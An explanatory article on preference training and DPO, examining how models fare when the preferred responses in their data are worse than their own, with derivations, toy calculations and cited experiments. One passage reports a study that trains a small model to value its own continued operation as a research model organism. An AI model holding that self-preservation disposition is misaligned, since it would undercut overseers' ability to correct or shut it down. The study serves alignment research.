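# Preference training when the model already outperforms the preferred responses

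## What is preference training, and what does it assume about its data?

Preference training is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. By this stage, the model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and usually also to follow instructions. Training on the comparisons shifts its answers towards the kind that people, or another model used in their place, rate as better.

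Developers like comparisons because people and AI models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why the data works so well. But a comparison shows only which of two answers is better, and both may be poor. If the model being trained already writes better answers than the preferred one, it is not obvious what it will learn from the comparison.

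### Imitation, reward models and reinforcement learning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these along a whole response gives the probability of that response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y_t its t-th token, and θ the model's adjustable parameters. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions. The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and training moves probability from some responses to others.

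The simplest way to do that is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies a prompt and a response, and training raises the probability of that response. The model learns to imitate the responses, so how well SFT works depends on how good they are.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for adding comparisons to demonstrations. The team, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked the models' outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and produces a single score. Third, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to make the policy more likely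 to generate responses that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The reward model gets its scores from comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

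The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The result depends only on the difference between the two scores r, so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. In *Lecture 2* of a course that goes with the textbook, Lambert also notes that adding a constant to all the scores leaves the preferences unchanged. The data is therefore relative before anyone chooses a loss.

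In reinforcement learning this does little harm by itself, because the reward model scores responses that the policy has just written, and training depends on how those scores compare with each other. Training also penalises drift from the starting model. Developers maximise the expected score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

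### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. Their derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution. For any reward r, the optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by a normalising factor Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Write π and π_ref for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response y after prompt x. Turning the equation round then expresses the reward through the policy:

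$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference. Z(x) cancels. What remains of the reward is the *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

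A response's implicit reward is β times the log of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. It is positive if the response has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and zero at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical.

Write y_c for the *chosen response*, the one marked better, and y_r for the *rejected response*. Together with their prompt they make up a *preference pair*. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all the pairs, is then

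$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training maximizes the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. At the start the difference is 0, so σ gives one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowers that of the rejected one by 2, with β at 0.1, the implicit rewards become 0.3 and −0.2, the difference becomes 0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.47. The formula includes no measure of the quality of either response or of the model, and the same difference can arise while both probabilities rise or both fall.

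DPO needs no text generation during training and can be implemented in a few lines of code, which made it the common choice outside the largest laboratories. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent models that used DPO or a related method, and says it can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### Where the responses come from

The recipe that Rafailov and colleagues outline assumes that the responses come from the model being trained. The developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, asks people which is better, and trains on the result. In practice, they note, people would rather reuse a public dataset than collect a new one. If the model that wrote the responses is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as the reference model. If it is not, they first fine-tune on the chosen responses, so that the reference model more closely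 resembles the unknown source. This step is sensible for a model weaker than the data, but it trains a stronger model to imitate answers worse than its own before preference training begins.

Researchers call responses *on-policy* when they come from the model in training, and *off-policy* when people or other models wrote them. The term "on-policy" is used a little loosely for preference data. Lambert applies it to responses from the current family of models, and a very recent version of the same model normally counts. Zhao and colleagues point out that this distinction is separate from whether training is *offline*, using a fixed set of pairs, or *online*, collecting new responses as the model changes. Offline training can use on-policy data. For example, a developer might sample 50,000 pairs from a model on Monday and train on them all week. This is offline training on data that was on-policy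 on Monday and becomes slightly less so with every update.

The responses in early preference data came from models close to the one being trained. Ouyang and colleagues mostly collected comparisons between outputs of their own supervised models, with some from models they had already trained by reinforcement learning. By contrast, according to Lambert, most of the popular public datasets for DPO-style training now contain synthetic preferences, in which a strong model rates the outputs of various other models. The chosen response in an on-policy pair is one the model being trained could have written itself, but in an off-policy pair it may be far above or well below that model's level.

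### A label is relative

Lambert's second lecture gives a typical pair of responses to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Any judge will choose the first. But the same judge would choose the vague answer over one that said the sky reflects the sea, and the resulting label would look the same. Lambert's textbook describes the chosen answer as often not correct in any global sense, only better than the alternatives shown, and allows that every answer shown may be wrong.

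Some datasets start with more information than a binary label. Annotators may grade responses from 1 to 5, or mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Practitioners usually still reduce these ratings to a binary label. UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic dataset, includes a score for every response, and practitioners usually make pairs by taking the highest-scoring response as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. The resulting label is the same for a pair scored 9 and 7 as for a pair scored 4 and 2.

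D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, give an example in which chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10, rejected ones 6, and the model's own responses generally 9. Even though every label is correct, making the chosen responses more likely may make the model worse, because they are generally worse than its own. The same responses could improve a weaker model, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the loss should account for whether the chosen responses are better or worse than the model's own.

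Their worry fits a common view of machine learning, that a model improves only on data better than what it can already produce. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) challenges that view. It proposes that preference training on some natural preference pairs improves a model even though the chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so that fine-tuning on that response hurts or at best does nothing. On this account, the model learns from the *quality gap*, or delta, which is the amount by which the chosen response is better than the rejected one. If the rejected response rates 6 and the chosen one 8, a model already at 9 could still improve by moving further in the same direction.

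The same pairs therefore support opposite predictions, that the model will fall towards 8 or that it will rise above 9. The predictions differ on whether the model generalises from a pair by treating the chosen response as a target or the contrast between the responses as a direction. If the better answers in a dataset differ from the worse ones mainly in checking their arithmetic, a model that still makes occasional arithmetic mistakes can improve, even if the better answers are clumsy. If they differ in something the model has long mastered, it can learn little from the contrast, so little would offset the harm from any pull towards the chosen text. Both effects could occur in the same training run.

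### Weak responses, wrong labels and weak judges

Two other faults in preference data are easy to mistake for this one. The scores below extend the 8/6/9 example.

| Situation | Chosen response | Rejected response | Model's own level | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak chosen response | 8 | 6 | 9 | correct |
| Wrong label | 6 | 8 | any | wrong |
| Weak judge, model's own responses | 8.9 or 9.1 | 9.1 or 8.9 | 9 | not much better than chance |

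Wrong labels are common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that annotators disagree, make mistakes and sometimes mix up the two responses, while standard DPO treats every label as true. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a classification task. The chosen response begins with the right category number, 13, but continues with a long string of unrequested problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The rejected response gives only the number 13 and a note that the item is a film.

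Researchers can measure the damage from such labels by flipping some on purpose. In one set of results in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the DPO model's win rate against the SFT model falls from 85.4% with no added flips to 80.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. Correcting suspect labels has the opposite effect. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model's scores contradicted, which made up 25% of one well-known dataset and 20% of another, and DPO gained more from the altered datasets than from the originals.

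None of this helps with the 8/6/9 case, and the mathematics of one repair makes it plain why. If each label has a known probability ε of being flipped, a method called robust DPO replaces the ordinary loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

which subtracts out the expected effect of the flipped pairs. Where every label is correct, ε is zero and the formula turns back into ordinary DPO. A dataset of 8s over 6s is free of label noise, so there is nothing for the correction to correct.

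Geng and colleagues separated the effect of the label from the effect of text quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs made of its own responses and those of a smaller 3B model from the same family. When its own responses were labeled as chosen, its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the labels were reversed, it fell to 63.2. These changes are small, but the two runs differed only in their labels.

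Weak judges are a particular problem for strong models. When both responses come from the model itself, their quality is often close, and the judge (a person, another model or a fixed rule) has to detect a small difference. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each, mostly from versions of the same Llama model. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from agreement about which prompts were hard. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and about two thirds of the comparisons ended in a tie. Picking the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the gain over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

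Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each alone, raised the captured gain from 21% to 61% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. But among the pairs that separate scoring had left tied, the direct comparison was right 94% of the time when the quality gap was large and 66% when it was small. Landesberg studied the selection of finished answers and did not train a model on the judge's choices, but the judge's errors would also matter for preference training. In the robust DPO formula, the denominator approaches zero as ε approaches one half, and the labels become uninformative, however good the responses are. A developer who replaces a public dataset with the model's own responses to avoid training on 8s therefore needs a judge that can tell an 8.9 from a 9.1.

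## How do chosen responses come to be worse than the model's own, and what does copying them do?

Developers end up training models on responses worse than the models' own mostly because preference datasets stay fixed while models improve. A public dataset contains responses from whatever models or people its makers could find at the time, and a model trained on it later may already write better ones.

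The UltraFeedback dataset came out in October 2023, and Meta released Llama-3-8B-Instruct about six months later, in April 2024. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and found that about 80% of the chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured strength by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. The site uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings like those in chess.

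The 80% figure is based on Elo ratings of whole models, not on comparisons between individual answers and what Llama would have written. A chosen response in UltraFeedback is usually the best-scoring of several, so it tends to be better than the average response from the model that wrote it. The share of chosen responses that are worse than Llama's own is therefore probably below 80%, but we can't tell from the ratings how far below.

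Whether a dataset is too old to help depends on the model being trained. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with UltraFeedback, then two years old, on two models whose only post-training had been supervised fine-tuning. The Llama-3.1-8B model's average score over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 51.4, and the Qwen-2.5-7B model's rose from 56.6 to 58.4.

### Human references

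Developers long treated human-written answers as the standard for a model to reach, and in machine translation the human version is called the gold reference. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) asked whether these references are as good as the name implies. They took 2,009 sentences per language direction from FLORES-200, a respected set of human translations, covering translation between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian in both directions. They then had GPT-4 and ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, translate the same sentences.

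The scores came from two large neural metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. Both can rate a translation using only the source sentence, so the human translation could be scored in the same way as the model's. The percentages show how often the model's translation scored higher than the human one.

| Direction | Model | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 73% | 60% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79% | 54% |
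| Out of English | ALMA-13B-LoRA | 42% | 35% |
| Out of English | GPT-4 | 49% | 38% |

The into-English results are weaker evidence of bad references than they seem. FLORES-200 began as English text, which translators then put into the other languages, so when models translate into English, the "reference" is the original sentence and their input is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference, which they fault for omitting information. Michel Martelly was president of Haiti, and the sentence means that this was his fifth electoral council. The Chinese translation wrongly says that he was selected for the council for the fifth time, and both models reproduced that mistake in English. A metric that compares the English only with the Chinese will tend to score the correct original lower than the models' translations.

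For translation from English, the references are human translations, and they scored slightly higher on average than the models' translations (87.9 on KIWI-XXL, against 87.3 for GPT-4 and 85.6 for ALMA). But the 2023 models scored higher than the references on between 35% and 49% of sentences. No human checked these comparisons, since the four bilingual raters whom Xu and colleagues recruited only compared two versions of ALMA with each other.

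In 2020, OpenAI researchers also found that people preferred a trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own. Meta reported in 2023 that the outputs of its fine-tuned Llama 2 models were often competitive with answers its annotators wrote, and it moved annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them.

Recent work on reasoning considers not only the quality of human answers but also how well they match the way the model reasons. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that human-written solutions may be terse or unlike the model's own reasoning, so fine-tuning on them can teach the model to imitate them superficially or memorize them without getting better at finding solutions itself. Small models may be affected most, because they struggle to reproduce an expert's format at all.

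### Always marking the human answer as better

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always labels the human answer as better than the model's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already been through SFT and reuses the same demonstrations. The model writes its own answer to each prompt, and without a judge, the human answer becomes the chosen response and the model's answer the rejected one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference and a parameter λ in place of β. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and the process repeats.

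This kind of training stops changing the model when the model's distribution over responses matches the human one. Both responses in a pair then come from the same distribution, so the average difference between their implicit rewards is zero after any update. Because the loss is convex, differences scattered around zero give a higher average loss than a difference of exactly zero. The unchanged model has a difference of exactly zero on every pair, so no update can lower the average loss.

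Chen and colleagues also derive the result of one perfectly optimised round from any other starting point:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

SPIN makes a response more likely if people write it more often than the model does, and less likely if they write it less often, regardless of its quality. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 90% of the time and the human demonstrators solve it 70% of the time. With λ at 1, the model's accuracy falls to 70% after one round. With λ at 2, it falls to 82% after one round and 77% after two, and keeps approaching 70%. When the model's answer is better than the human one, SPIN still marks it as rejected, so the pair has a wrong label as well as a weak chosen response.

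Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed human target imposes a "ceiling" on the model, but their experiments stayed below it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 prompts from the UltraChat dataset, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2, with gains shrinking each round to almost nothing. But UltraChat's makers generated its dialogues with OpenAI's commercial models, so the "human" response in each pair came from an AI system that was probably much better than the model being trained. The results therefore don't show what happens to a model that starts out better than its demonstrators.

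Training can run into problems even before the model matches the demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that when the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two implicit rewards cancel and the loss becomes a constant, so the pair gives no guidance and training can become unstable. They add a comparison between the current model's answers and those of the initial model, which still provides a contrast after the gap to the demonstrations has closed. *SPACE* (2025) reports that the implicit reward of the human-written responses can also fall under SPIN.

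### A weaker writer or only a different one?

Geng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on the responses of weaker models lowered its scores. Experiments from 2026 suggest that copying a weaker teacher only partly explains the drop, because imitating a stronger model can harm a model just as much.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prepared responses to 80,000 programming-contest questions in several ways and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each version. Qwen3-8B is a small model that writes out its thinking before it answers. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger and better model. The scores are percentages on two programming benchmarks.

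| Who wrote the training responses | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 18.8 |
| Teacher wrote everything | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| Student wrote the thinking, teacher the final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 |
| Student wrote everything, working from a teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 |
| Student wrote five responses, teacher picked the best | 54.6 | 18.3 |
| Teacher wrote the substance, student the connecting text | 62.9 | 25.4 |

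The last row is Huang and colleagues' own method. The student begins, typically with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see". The two models then take turns, writing at most 20 tokens at a time. Small classifiers find the point where the text switches between connecting phrases and problem-solving, in either direction. The program discards everything after that point, and the other model takes over. The student writes the final answer alone.

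So the teacher had much to teach Qwen3-8B, but the student improved only when the training responses were in its own style. The table's other results don't fully fit the general trend Huang and colleagues describe, in which more teacher text does more harm. On LiveCodeBench-V5, the worst result came from responses in which the teacher wrote only the final answer. Even training on responses that the student had written itself from the teacher's answers lowered its score by several points.

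De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, came closer to isolating style. They tried to give a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, concern for animal welfare in one set of runs and attachment to its own continued operation in another. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial answers. Different models then rewrote them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on each set of rewrites. Before training, the model scored 73% to 74% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

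After training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or the stronger Sonnet-5, the student model scored between 57% and 60%. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67% for the animal-welfare trait and 69% for self-preservation, and rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger related model, gave nearly identical results. The less probable the text was under the student model, the more its score fell, and using a stronger teacher did not reduce the loss. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that they could not vary the teacher and the text's improbability separately. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they found no clear difference between the writers, and on mathematics problems all the trained models' scores fell by about the same amount.

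If a model gets worse because it copies a weaker teacher, a stronger teacher should prevent this. If it gets worse because it has adopted a style in which it reasons badly, a stronger teacher will not help, but some training in its old style should help, even on unrelated material.

De la Fuente and Conmy's larger experiment fits the second account. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers by Claude Opus, and its GPQA score fell from 70% to 48%. When they mixed in 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic instructions, the score after training was 69%. With Sonnet's answers to the same instructions instead, it was 39%. Much of the loss came from the model failing to finish its answers. In one run that updated all of the model's parameters, the share of questions on which it gave a readable final answer dropped from about 98% to 71%, and allowing longer responses did not help. But the trained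 models also did worse on the questions they finished, so unfinished answers don't explain all of the loss.

Weak teachers' errors still matter, because rewording a chosen response in the model's own style won't correct a wrong fact or add a missing check. Public preference data can combine such errors with a style unlike the model's. Removing the poor responses leaves good ones in that foreign style, and these can still do harm if the model imitates them.

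Older datasets also fit reasoning models poorly because they mostly contain finished answers with no thinking before them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples whose reasoning was either empty or missing. The model rapidly stopped producing valid reasoning, but its accuracy on the chemistry questions it was being trained for went up, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have seen an improvement.

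### How to tell whether a dataset is out of date

The most direct check is to compare each chosen response with a fresh one from the model. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) does this at the start of every training pass through the data. The model writes one response to each prompt, and a reward model scores both that response and the chosen one. If the fresh response scores higher, the program permanently removes the pair. Repeating the check matters because a chosen response that beats the model's own on the first pass may not do so on a later one.

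Morimura and colleagues tested the filter on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using public data in which a quarter of the responses were the originals and the model had written the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. On helpfulness prompts, models trained with ordinary DPO won 54% of the comparisons and those trained with filtered DPO won 63%. On harmlessness prompts, they won 89% and 94% respectively. The researchers note that their models were small, that the method needs a reward model, and that it ignores the rejected response.

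A single fresh sample is also a noisy standard. Suppose that the chosen responses are exactly as good as the model's own, with the same spread of quality. A chosen response survives m passes only if it beats all m fresh samples, which has a probability of 1/(m + 1) because each of the m + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. Half the pairs remain after one pass and a sixth after five, even though the dataset was never out of date. To allow for error, Morimura and colleagues tried dropping a pair only when the fresh response won by a margin, but this generally made the results worse. Comparing the chosen response with the median of several samples would be a fairer test, but it would take more computation.

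Developers who only want to know whether a dataset is worth using can rely on an average instead of individual verdicts. They sample a response from the model for each of a few hundred prompts and count how often a judge prefers it to the chosen one. The judge's errors matter less here, but they don't cancel out. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly, it will report a win rate of 65% when the true rate is 80%, because such mistakes pull the rate towards 50%. That level of error is realistic. When Djuhera and colleagues checked the existing labels in four popular datasets, including UltraFeedback, with a separate reward model, it agreed with only 70% to 80% of them.

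Systematic bias is more dangerous because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Many judges favour longer answers, which is why AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used, has a length-controlled version. If a new model writes longer answers than the models behind an old dataset, a judge with this bias will make the dataset look more outdated than it is. A preference for headings and bullet points, or for the style of the judge's own model family, works the same way. Comparing only responses of similar length and repeating the count with a judge from another family will catch some of these biases. A dataset may also be far below the model in mathematics and still above it in poetry, and an average won't show this.

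The remaining test, which needs no judge, is to fine-tune a copy of the model on a small sample of the chosen responses and measure whether it gets better or worse. A decline means that the responses are bad for this model to imitate, but it does not explain why. Huang and colleagues' evidence suggests that even excellent responses can cause a decline if their style is foreign to the model. Fine-tuning a second copy on the model's own rewording of the same responses would help separate the effects of style from those of content.

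*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate (the size of each training step) can greatly reduce the damage to general abilities, so a trial with too high a learning rate may make a harmless dataset look harmful. The chemistry example shows that a trial may also miss real harm if it measures too little.

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses also ignores the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues scored three versions of each translation and paired the highest-scoring, as chosen, with the lowest, as rejected. Fine-tuning ALMA on the chosen translations alone lowered its average XCOMET score for translation out of English from 92.8 to 92.5. A developer who tested the data this way would have discarded it. But when Xu and colleagues kept the same imitation term and added a loss that contrasts the chosen translation with the rejected one, the score rose to 94.1.

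## What does the DPO loss do when the chosen response is worse than the model's own?

Supervised fine-tuning always makes the chosen response more likely, but DPO can lower its loss whether that response becomes more or less likely. The effect on a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones depends on which responses gain probability and which lose it.

### The gradient

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Training computes the gradient of the loss and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Write u for the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that the loss on a single pair is −log σ(u). Lambert derives the gradient with the chain rule, starting with how the loss changes with u:

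$$\frac{d}{du}\big(-\log\sigma(u)\big) = -(1-\sigma(u)) = -\sigma(-u)$$

Next comes how u changes with the parameters. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out:

$$\nabla u = \beta\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad g_c = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x), \quad g_r = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$$

Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,(g_c - g_r)$$

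The factor σ(−u) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected response's implicit reward is much higher than the chosen response's, and close to 0 when it is much lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight can cause the model to degenerate.

At the start of training, u is zero, so a pair with a chosen response scored 8 and a rejected response scored 6 gets a weight of one half, whether the model's own responses usually score 9 or 5.

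### Three ways to lower the loss

Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO update as making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that it can also make both responses more likely, or both less likely.

Which one occurs depends on how far the two gradients overlap. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, approximate the effect of one small step on the two log-probabilities:

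$$\Delta\log\pi_c \approx C\,(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_r \approx C\,(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2)$$

C is the step size times β times the weight. The inner product g_c · g_r is large when parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. The numbers below are invented to illustrate each case, and changes are in units of C.

| Outcome | ‖g_c‖² | ‖g_r‖² | g_c · g_r | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
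|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | 4 | 9 | 1 | +3 | −8 |
| Both down | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| Both up | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities grows by C‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step on a pair never narrows it. But the loss depends only on this gap, so very different changes can give the same loss. If the chosen response's log-probability changes by +7 and the rejected response's by +2, or by −2 and −7, the loss is 0.47, the same as for +3 and −2 in the earlier example.

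Yuan and colleagues show two training runs on a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both tended to rise in one run and to fall in the other. With DPO on the Mistral 7B model, both tended to fall. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also shows both falling in a 410-million-parameter model.

For a model that usually writes 9s, the clearest danger is raising the probability of both an 8 and a 6, because that probability has to come from other responses, including the 9s. If both become less likely, the result depends on which other responses gain. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) notes that offline DPO changes the probabilities of all these other responses without any supervision. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), making an already unlikely response less likely tends to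 concentrate probability on what the model already favours. That could be harmless or even useful here if the model favours its own 9s.

### A toy example

DPO can also make a model worse when it has its textbook effect of raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt. Its usual answer has quality 9 and probability 0.90, the chosen response has quality 8 and probability 0.08, and the rejected response has quality 6 and probability 0.02. The mean quality of its answers is 8.86.

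Each response has a *logit*, a number that the model turns into a probability by exponentiating it and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all the responses. In a real model, the logits belong to single tokens. The sum is the same for the chosen and rejected responses, so it cancels when DPO takes the difference of their log-probabilities. A DPO step therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and does not change the logit of the usual answer.

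If training moves the two logits by +1 and −1, it multiplies 0.08 by 2.718 and divides 0.02 by 2.718, giving 0.217 and 0.007. Adding the unchanged 0.90 gives a total of about 1.125. Dividing 0.90, 0.217 and 0.007 by that total gives new probabilities of 0.800, 0.193 and 0.007, and the mean quality falls to 8.79.

The model's usual answer lost a tenth of the total probability even though its logit didn't change. The chosen response gained 0.113, and the rejected response started with a probability of only 0.02, so most of the gain came from the usual answer.

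The same pair can raise mean quality when the model often writes the rejected response. If the probabilities start at 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, the same shift changes them to 0.544, 0.296 and 0.160. Mean quality rises from 7.70 to 8.22, and the response with quality 9 also becomes more likely.

### When does a small step help?

A short calculation shows what separates the two cases. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard formula for how probabilities respond to small changes in logits z:

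$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average logit change, weighted by probability. A response whose logit stays put still loses probability if the average goes up. Now let q_i be the quality of response i and Q the mean quality. Multiplying each change in probability by q_i and adding them up gives

$$\Delta Q \approx \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i\,(q_i - Q)$$

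For a DPO step, the chosen logit changes by some small amount s, the rejected logit by −s, and every other logit by zero. What is left is

$$\Delta Q \approx s\,\big[\,p_r\,(Q - q_r) - p_c\,(Q - q_c)\,\big]$$

Quality rises when p_r(Q − q_r) is greater than p_c(Q − q_c). The left side is the quality gained by making the rejected response less likely. It depends on how often the model writes that response and how far the response's quality is below the model's average. The right side is the quality lost by making the chosen response more likely.

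With the first set of probabilities, the benefit is 0.02 × 2.86, or 0.057, and the harm is 0.08 × 0.86, or 0.069, so the step does more harm than good. With the second set, the benefit is 0.68. The harm is negative because the chosen response is better than the model's average of 7.70, though still worse than its best answer. In this toy setting, a chosen response can therefore be worse than what the model usually writes and still raise the average.

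A much worse rejected response also changes the result. If its quality is 2 instead of 6, with the first set of probabilities, mean quality starts at 8.78 and rises at first, because the benefit is 0.136 and the harm is 0.062. But each step makes the rejected response rarer and the chosen one more common, so by a shift of 1 the benefit has fallen to 0.044 and the harm has grown to 0.147.

The table follows mean quality as the shift grows, with the DPO loss for β at 0.1 in the last row.

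| Starting probabilities (own, chosen, rejected) | Rejected quality | No shift | Shift 0.4 | Shift 1 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 6 | 8.86 | 8.85 | 8.79 | 8.36 |
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 6 | 7.70 | 7.96 | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 2 | 8.78 | 8.79 | 8.76 | 8.36 |
| DPO loss in all three cases | | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

When the rejected response has quality 2, the model's quality peaks at a shift of about 0.4 and drops below its starting point before the shift reaches 0.8. The loss keeps falling throughout, and the weight σ(−u) has only gone from 0.50 to 0.45 at a shift of 1, so neither shows when quality peaks. To stop at the peak, a developer would have to sample answers during training and score them.

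When training stops matters even in the favourable case. If the model initially writes the rejected response 40% of the time, quality peaks at about 8.32, near a shift of 1.7, and then declines. With unlimited training on this one pair, the chosen response would have all the probability, and quality in every row would end at 8.

### Win rates and the quality of the data

Real datasets may compare a response with several others, and judges don't always agree. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a theorem for this more general case. It compares two win rates for a response y, both averaged over the opponents y′ that it meets in the data:

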